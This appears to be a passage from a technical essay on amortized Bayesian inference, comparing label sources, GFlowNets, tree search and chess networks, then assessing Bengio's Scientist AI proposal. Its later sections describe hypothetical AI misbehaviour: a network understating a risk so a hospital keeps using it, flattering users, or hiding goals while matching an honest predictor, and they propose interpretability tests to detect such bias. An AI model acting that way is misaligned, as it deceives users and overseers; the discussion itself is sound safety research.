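Suppose a network receives the number of heads and has to output the posterior mean. Its label could be the value of θ from one joint sample, or the average of 100 independent draws from a sampler. The table also includes a faulty sampler whose draws are too high by 0.02 on average but have the same spread.

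| Label when the data are 7 heads | Mean of the labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One joint sample | 0.667 | 0.13 |
| Average of 100 draws, exact sampler | 0.667 | 0.013 |
| Average of 100 draws, biased sampler | 0.687 | 0.013 |

If training minimises the squared error, the expected loss for an output q is

(q − mean of the labels)² + variance of the labels

The variance does not depend on q, so the best output is the mean of the labels. Bias shifts this mean, though noise does not, so the network learns 0.687 from the biased sampler, and more labels from that sampler will not correct it. The average of 43 joint samples has a standard error of 0.02, so with more samples than that, their average is typically more accurate than the biased labels.

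Collecting joint samples can take many simulations, however. All eleven possible numbers of heads are equally likely under this prior, so collecting 100 joint samples with 7 heads takes about 1,100 simulations. If the network only has to handle 7 heads, the sampler can produce 100 labels with 100 draws. If the network has to handle every result, the other 1,000 simulations provide about 100 labels for each of the other ten results, and the sampler would need 1,100 draws too.

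Seeing the same data repeatedly takes more simulations if the network receives the flips in order. A particular sequence with 7 heads comes up on average once in 1,320 simulations, so seeing it 100 times would take about 132,000. In realistic problems the same data may never come up twice. The network then has to combine evidence from different datasets, for example by learning that the order of the flips is irrelevant. Müller and colleagues build this into their transformer by giving it no information about the order of the data points.

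In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how well networks learn from noisy and biased labels. Their targets were scores used to explain machine-learning models, such as how much each training image contributes to a model's accuracy. Like posteriors, these scores are averages that take too much computation to calculate exactly. In one experiment, they estimated each image's score from only five random samples. The estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with near-exact scores, while the output of a network trained on them had a correlation of 0.81. The network did better than its labels because it could pool information from similar images. In another test, labels from an estimator with a known bias gave poor results, as the formula predicts.

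### What the source of the labels can change

The two methods would be equivalent if the sampler were exact. If an exact sampler replaces the hypothesis in a joint sample with a new draw from the posterior for the same data, the new pair has probability p(d) · p(h|d). This equals p(h) · p(d|h), the probability of the original pair. For any setting of its parameters, a network therefore has the same expected loss on both kinds of pairs, so both kinds of training have the same optimum. Averaging 100 draws for each label makes the loss less noisy but does not change the optimum.

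The source of the labels therefore cannot by itself require a network to search internally. If computing a certain posterior in one forward pass requires comparing hypotheses, the network has to compare them with either kind of label. A shortcut, such as counting heads and adding one, would also work equally well for both. As with the three programs for Nim, you could not tell from the outputs which method the network had learned.

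In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on joint samples to produce samples from the posteriors of common statistical models. On real-world datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from leading MCMC and variational methods (variational methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior). The comparison did not include a second network trained on a sampler's output, so it does not show whether the source of the labels affects what a network learns internally.

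In practice, samplers are inexact and training is finite, so the two methods can still produce different networks, partly because they can train on different data. Joint samples include each kind of data as often as the prior and the simulator generate it. Under a prior that made nearly all coins close to fair, ten heads in a row would come up only about once in a thousand simulations, so the network would train on few examples of it. With a sampler, researchers can choose which data to label. Korattikara and colleagues point out that this choice determines where the student will be accurate. For their small problem they drew inputs from a wide area, including far from the training data, but for handwritten digits they only added slight noise to the training images.

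Papamakarios and Murray show that joint samples can also concentrate on the data of interest. They replace the prior with a distribution that favours hypotheses likely to produce data like the observation, then correct the network's output for the change. In one simple test, a network trained on 10,000 simulations from the prior was accurate for a wide range of observations, while one trained on 1,800 targeted simulations was accurate only near the chosen observation. A network that handles only similar data also has a simpler function to learn, and they found that a smaller network was enough.

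The two methods also have different sources of error. Training on joint samples introduces no sampler bias, though both methods give misleading posteriors if the prior or the model is wrong. Korattikara and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler is slightly biased and that the student inherits the bias. They suggest using an exact sampler, which would lengthen training. A constant error like the 0.02 in the coin example would be fairly harmless. A sampler that missed a whole cluster of plausible hypotheses would do more harm, because the network would learn to give those hypotheses almost no probability.

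The errors of joint samples are mostly random. Covert and colleagues prove that noisier labels slow training for linear models. In the coin problem, 100 joint samples match the precision of one label averaged over 100 draws. But those 100 draws also take a lot of compute, and successive MCMC draws tend to resemble each other. Korattikara and colleagues ran the sampler for 100,000 steps to get about 1,000 usable networks for their small problem. Covert and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of compute is better used to produce many noisy labels or fewer accurate ones.

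The choice often depends on what researchers can compute. To draw joint samples, they need a simulator but no formula for the likelihood. Running MCMC doesn't require a simulator, but they usually need to be able to calculate p(h) · p(d|h).

### Learning from a score

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, need the same score as MCMC but don't learn from joint samples or a sampler's output. A GFlowNet builds a hypothesis piece by piece and is trained to produce each complete hypothesis with a probability proportional to that hypothesis's score. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to train language models. In one application, the data are the beginning and end of a story, and the hypothesis is the missing sentence. The score is the probability that the original language model gives to the whole story with that sentence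 in place. This is easy to calculate for any one sentence, but there are too many possible sentences to add it up over all of them.

The training loss compares stopping at one point in a text with continuing and stopping later. Suppose the network has written A, which would score 6 as a complete text, and the only possible continuation is AB, which would score 2. If it stops at A with probability s, the loss is

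[log (6 · (1 − s) / (2 · s))]²

At s = 0.5 the loss is (log 3)² ≈ 1.21. It falls to zero at s = 0.75, where the network writes A three times as often as AB. Hu and colleagues add up terms like this for every pair of stopping points in a text. If the network has enough capacity, the loss can reach zero on all texts at once, and the network then samples from the exact posterior. GFlowNets therefore have the same optimum as the other two methods.

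The training texts come from the network itself, from a version of it with altered randomness, and from a store of earlier texts. This process resembles the reward training of the Sokoban agents more than imitation, which matters for whether such a network could become an agent. But ordinary reinforcement learning only rewards high scores and doesn't require the network to produce texts in the right proportions. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a language model to pick whole numbers at random. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, taught it to give valid numbers but left some far more common than others, because every valid number earned the same reward. With GFlowNet training, the model's divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

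They also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to add and subtract several numbers in written steps, using a calculator that handles two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers.

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet did much better, including on problems longer than any it trained on. But the results measure how often the answers were correct, not how closely the model's written solutions follow the posterior. The GFlowNet also started with 50 worked solutions in its store of texts, so it did not have to discover the format.

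Hu and colleagues describe exploration as an open problem, especially for more complex hypotheses. If training never includes a certain kind of good hypothesis, the network can give that kind far too little probability and still have a low loss on the texts that training does include. MCMC has a similar weakness when it fails to reach a cluster. Joint samples avoid this problem because the simulator starts from the hypothesis, so every cluster appears in training in proportion to its prior probability.

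## Whether results from games carry over to posteriors

Training a chess policy or a posterior network compresses a slow, case-by-case computation into a network that responds quickly. If this compression led Leela to look ahead, it might also lead a posterior network to compare hypotheses internally. But Leela's look-ahead may come from the structure of chess rather than imitation, and posteriors differ from game moves in ways that could change what a network learns.

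### Choosing actions as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews a framework that turns the choice of actions into a posterior. It adds an imaginary observation that the agent acted optimally, which *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) calls an optimality variable. The higher the reward, the more probable this observation is. If each plan has a certain outcome, its posterior probability is proportional to

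prior × exp(total reward)

For example, two plans with equal priors and guaranteed rewards of 2 and 1 have posterior probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, so an agent that samples from this posterior usually picks the better plan.

Levine shows that control is equivalent to exact inference only when each action's outcome is certain. When chance is involved, control corresponds to variational inference, which is an approximation. Suppose one plan gives a certain reward of 1, and another has a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise gives nothing. The gamble's average reward is only 0.1, but exact inference gives it a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 ≈ 221, against e ≈ 2.7 for the safe plan, so its posterior probability is 99 per cent. This happens because exact inference in effect raises the odds of winning. Variational inference keeps those odds fixed and gives the gamble a probability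 of 29 per cent.

The exact calculation would be right for someone who has evidence that a person did well and wants to know whether they gambled, but not for someone deciding whether to gamble. Control and inference are mathematically close enough to share methods, but an agent can choose only its actions, not how chance events turn out. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) adds that an agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to infer how that environment works, and reviews a modification of the framework that accounts for this.

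### A tree search that samples hypotheses

In *Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Buesing, Heess and Weber (2019) used the connection in the other direction, adapting tree search to sample from distributions such as posteriors. Their program, TreeSample, builds a hypothesis by setting one variable at a time. Each node of its tree is a partly specified hypothesis, and each branch is a possible value for the next variable. TreeSample can make only a limited number of score calculations, and it allocates them with a selection rule like AlphaZero's.

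The main change is that TreeSample passes a sum (in logarithms) up the tree, where a game program passes up an average or a maximum. Suppose a hypothesis can begin with A or B. The two completions of A score 5 and 1, and the two completions of B both score 4. A program looking for the best hypothesis would begin with A. But the posterior probability of B is 8/14, or 57 per cent, because its completions have a higher total.

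In one test, the hypotheses had ten variables with five values each, or almost ten million combinations, and each variable interacted only with its neighbours in a chain. With 10,000 score calculations, TreeSample's KL divergence from the true distribution averaged 0.53. Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method that extends many hypotheses in parallel, averaged 1.94 and needed more than 30 times as many calculations to match TreeSample. When the variables came in a shuffled order, an early choice could turn out badly much later. TreeSample could go back and try another branch, and its divergence was 3.41, compared with 7.08 for Sequential Monte Carlo.

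Buesing and colleagues then trained networks to predict the values in TreeSample's trees, using problems with 20 yes-or-no variables and 2,500 score calculations per problem. The table shows the median change in error relative to TreeSample without a network, so lower is better.

| Training problems | Network alone | Network with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| The test problem itself, simple network | −3.61 | −3.63 |
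| Different problems with 20 variables, graph network | −2.05 | −2.23 |
| Different problems with 12 variables, graph network | −2.12 | −2.22 |
| Different problems with 24 variables, graph network | −1.83 | −2.35 |

The network alone was almost as accurate as the network with search, whereas the gap in chess is much larger. In the first row, the network may have memorised the tree for one problem. The other rows are more interesting because the network faced new problems, although the results varied a lot between runs. However, the network sets one variable at a time, so drawing a hypothesis takes about twenty steps rather than a single pass. Each problem also has only about a million combinations.

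The graph network may not have learned to search. It passes messages between connected variables, much as an older algorithm called belief propagation does. On chains, belief propagation gives the exact answer in time proportional to the chain's length, without trying complete hypotheses. Like the nim-sum, it can reproduce the results of an exhaustive search without searching. Buesing and colleagues measured the network's accuracy, which cannot show whether it learned something similar.

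### Visit counts and Bayes' rule

The training targets in games and inference also have similar formulas. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate

λ · P / (α − Q)

where P is the network's prior for a move and Q is the value the search found. The constant α makes the shares add up to one. The number λ sets how much the prior matters, and equals

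c · √N / (A + N)

for N simulations and A legal moves. The approximation works because each simulation goes to a move whose visit share is no higher than its share under the formula. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the formula as the policy that makes every move's sum of value and exploration bonus equal. That was nearly true of the invented position with moves A, B and C after a hundred visits. The next table applies the formula to that position, where λ is about 0.097, and compares it with the exponential form, prior × exp(value/λ).

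| Move | Prior | Value | Visit share | Grill and colleagues' formula | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.30 | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| B | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| C | 20% | 0.17 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The exponential formula has the form of a Bayesian update if value/λ is the logarithm of the likelihood. It and the visit-count formula both maximise the average value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior, but they measure the distance from the prior in opposite directions. For two moves with equal priors, values of 0.6 and 0.4, and λ = 0.1, α in the visit-count formula is about 0.662. That formula then gives the moves 81 and 19 per cent, while the exponential formula gives 88 and 12, and the two can differ by more than this in other cases.

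More importantly, a longer search concentrates its visits more heavily on one move, even if the values stay the same. With c = 1, λ falls from 0.1 after about 100 simulations to 0.01 after about 10,000, and the visit-count formula then gives 98 and 2 per cent instead of 81 and 19. A sampler that runs a hundred times longer on the same data should still give 88 and 12 per cent, with less random error, because a posterior becomes sharper only with more evidence. A visit share is therefore not the probability that a move is best, and Grill and colleagues note that "prior" in AlphaZero does not have its Bayesian meaning.

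### How much the differences matter

A game label ranks actions a player could take, while a posterior assigns probabilities to hypotheses whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone does. For internal search, this difference matters less when a network learns from a fixed set of labelled positions, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks did, than when the network's own moves determine which positions it meets, as in self-play. With a fixed set, the network's guesses don't affect what it sees next, and gradient descent adjusts its output towards a target distribution in the same way whether the options are chess moves or diseases.

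The need for calibration could make a network either more or less likely to search internally. A chess player can stop thinking about a move after finding a clearly better one, but an accurate posterior depends on the total weight of all the alternatives. Keeping track of rival hypotheses is therefore more useful to a network that outputs posteriors, but the full calculation is also harder to fit into a fixed number of layers. A network that can't fit it would have to use a shortcut, such as counting heads, or an approximation based on stored patterns.

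Another objection is that the expert in a game improves along with its apprentice, while the true posterior for a given model and dataset never changes. But look-ahead does not require targets that change as the network improves, at least in Leela's case. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so its own progress did not change its labels. The targets in amortized inference are not always fixed either, since Li and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses that MCMC produced by improving the network's own guesses.

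The lack of exact rules seems a stronger reason for caution. Leela can apply what it has learned about rook moves to any square, and the Sokoban networks can extend a route with the same small filters everywhere on the board. A simulator for a scientific model also has exact rules, but they produce data from hypotheses, while the network has to infer hypotheses from data. For questions about medicine or politics, there may be no simulator at all. Even where the rules are known, the data may not have a chessboard-like layout that helps researchers guess where to look for a later move.

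The analogy with games is strongest when a network builds a hypothesis in pieces, as a GFlowNet does. To choose the first piece correctly, the network needs the total score of everything that could follow, as in the choice between A and B above. It could compute this by representing possible completions, which would be a form of look-ahead, or it could recognise promising beginnings. The analogy is weakest when a simple summary of the data determines the answer.

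### Searching for hypotheses and planning actions

A posterior network that searched internally would not necessarily be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on the actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes in its environment over others. The next table applies this account to a network that answers medical questions.

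| What the network does | Example | Is it agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares hypotheses | Works out whether flu or pneumonia better explains a cough | No |
| Predicts what people will do | Estimates whether the patient will plan around the side effects of a drug | No |
| Ranks actions by how well they serve a given goal | Estimates which treatment is most likely to cure the patient | Only as part of a system that acts on the ranking |
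| Chooses its answer for the effect the answer will have | Understates a risk so that the hospital keeps using the network | Yes |

Leela's policy is closest to the third row. It ranks moves by how well they serve the goal of winning, and a program plays the top-ranked move. Bengio and colleagues count a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, even though it can act only on the board. They also cite a chess network that proposes a move instantly as an example of "implicit planning". The experiments on Leela support the claim that it plans implicitly only for some positions, and p.b. would dispute the claim even for those.

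The behaviour in the last row also does not require internal look-ahead. A network rewarded in training for pleasing its users could learn to flatter them through simple associations. A network that can predict the effects of its answers would be better able to exploit users, but it would also need a reason to prefer one effect to another.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a system, the Scientist AI, that would be very intelligent without having goals. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Its inference machine would be a network trained by amortized inference to give the probability of any answer to any question. The paper uses Go to explain why these two parts should be separate. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Similarly, a compact theory of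 the world could generate unlimited examples for training the inference machine.

The paper's main reason for expecting this network not to develop goals is that its training objective would not depend on events in the outside world. The objective also has only one optimal answer to each consistent question, so the network could not choose between equally accurate answers based on their effects. The network would keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

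The results from games indicate that a lack of memory does not prevent planning within a single answer, since Leela has no memory between positions and there is some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence. Such a network could also rebuild the same plan each time it received similar information. The unique optimum constrains a perfectly trained network, but the Nim experiments show that training can end far from the optimum even when a very short program would reach it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real training will only approximate the right probabilities.

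The paper also proposes using extra computation when the system answers a question. The system would write explanations and use them to improve its first estimate, which the paper compares to AlphaGo's tree search. If posterior networks resemble chess networks, this step could help a lot on hard questions, because Leela's policy is far weaker than the search it imitates. Buesing and colleagues' results suggest a smaller gain on small problems.

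In practice, the world model may depend on the inference machine to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and theories whose fit is too hard to estimate would get less weight. The training target would then depend partly on the network's own abilities, much as AlphaZero's labels do.

### Objections and later versions

Critics of question-answering AI have long pointed out that answers affect the world through the people who read them. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, so more than one forecast may be accurate if published. The 2025 paper proposes asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, instead propose asking what would happen if the system gave each of several possible answers. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is still an open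 problem.

Paul Christiano raised a different worry in 2016, that the posterior itself could give weight to theories that contain hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal makes a theory longer, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. This is a reasonable argument about which theories the posterior favours, but it does not cover the network that approximates the posterior, since that network is trained by gradient descent, which does not always find the simplest program. Hubinger and colleagues' concern about learned optimisers applies to that network. A predictor that gives the same answers as an honest one to all training questions, but pursues a goal on others, has the same training loss as the honest one.

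Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by requiring training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no update depends on what happens when people use the network's predictions. They argue that a dangerous network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such networks should be very rare among the possible starting points, and that nothing in training would directly select for them. From assumptions of this kind, they prove that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous network. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise says that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

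This argument depends mainly on coordinated errors being rare enough in trained networks. Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest that one learned tendency, such as a preference for safe moves, can cause errors in thousands of positions. These errors are not strategic, and the 2026 paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. But the errors show that a network can develop a consistent bias without any training signal in the positions where the bias causes them. A bias that made many harms look less likely could arise similarly, for example if most alarming claims in the training data were false.

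More computing power may not remove such errors. According to the 2025 paper, the world model can supply as many training examples as developers have the computing power to generate. Leela's training search could also have labelled the forgotten puzzles correctly, but those positions probably never came up in training. The Scientist AI would need a way to find the questions its network gets most wrong. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as the problem of exploration.

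In the 2026 paper, the system can answer directly or average over explanations proposed by a separate network, the Explainer. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the part proposing explanations can be less trustworthy, provided the part judging them is neutral. This would put much of the search in written explanations that people can inspect, though the judging network could still search internally. The system's makers also do not intend it to remain only a predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the same mathematics could be used to build an agent on top of it, with similar guarantees.

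### Testing a posterior network

Researchers could adapt the chess tests to find out how a posterior network works. They would need problems with a known posterior and hypotheses that are easy to distinguish.

Suppose a machine fails if and only if part A or part B is broken. A has a 10 per cent chance of being broken and B, independently, has a 20 per cent chance. The machine has failed, and an inspector who is right 90 per cent of the time has reported on B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is broken is 14 per cent if the inspector says B is broken and 80 per cent if the inspector says B is fine. The researchers would train a network on many machines with more parts and more kinds of evidence, and ask it only about A.

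Patching the inspector's report would change the answer however the network works, so it would reveal as little as patching the altered square in a chess puzzle. The place to patch is wherever the network represents the state of B, which the question does not mention. A probe could find it. The researchers could then run four tests:

1. Take the representation of B from a run in which the inspector says it is fine, and insert it into a run in which the inspector says it is broken. The network's probability for A should rise from 14 to about 80 per cent.
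2. Replace the representation of B with one from a run with different evidence of the same strength, such as a service record. The answer should stay the same. A network with separate associations for reports and service records would probably fail this test.
3. Remove every example that combines two particular kinds of evidence from the training data, then check whether the network still combines them correctly.
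4. Change the weight of one complete explanation. If the inspector says that B is fine, removing the explanation "A broken, B fine" should lower the probability of A from 80 to 10 per cent.

The fourth test is the most relevant to internal search, because a network that used belief propagation could pass the first three without representing a complete explanation. For comparison, the researchers should patch a part that cannot cause the failure, make random changes of the same size, and train the same probes on an untrained network and on the raw input. They should include cases the network gets wrong, since Leela's look-ahead also appears in puzzles it fails. Repeating the tests on one network trained on joint samples and another trained on a sampler's output would show whether a search-like teacher makes a difference.

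Testing for planned effects on the world requires a different experiment. The researchers could give the network pairs of questions with identical evidence about A, but tell it in one of them that the operator will scrap the machine if the answer is above 50 per cent. Scrapping the machine later does not change whether A is broken now, so the answers should be the same. If they differ, patching the network's representation of the operator's decision would show whether that representation caused the difference. The researchers should also run the test on a network they have deliberately rewarded for keeping machines in use. If the test misses the bias in that network, a negative result for the posterior network would mean little.
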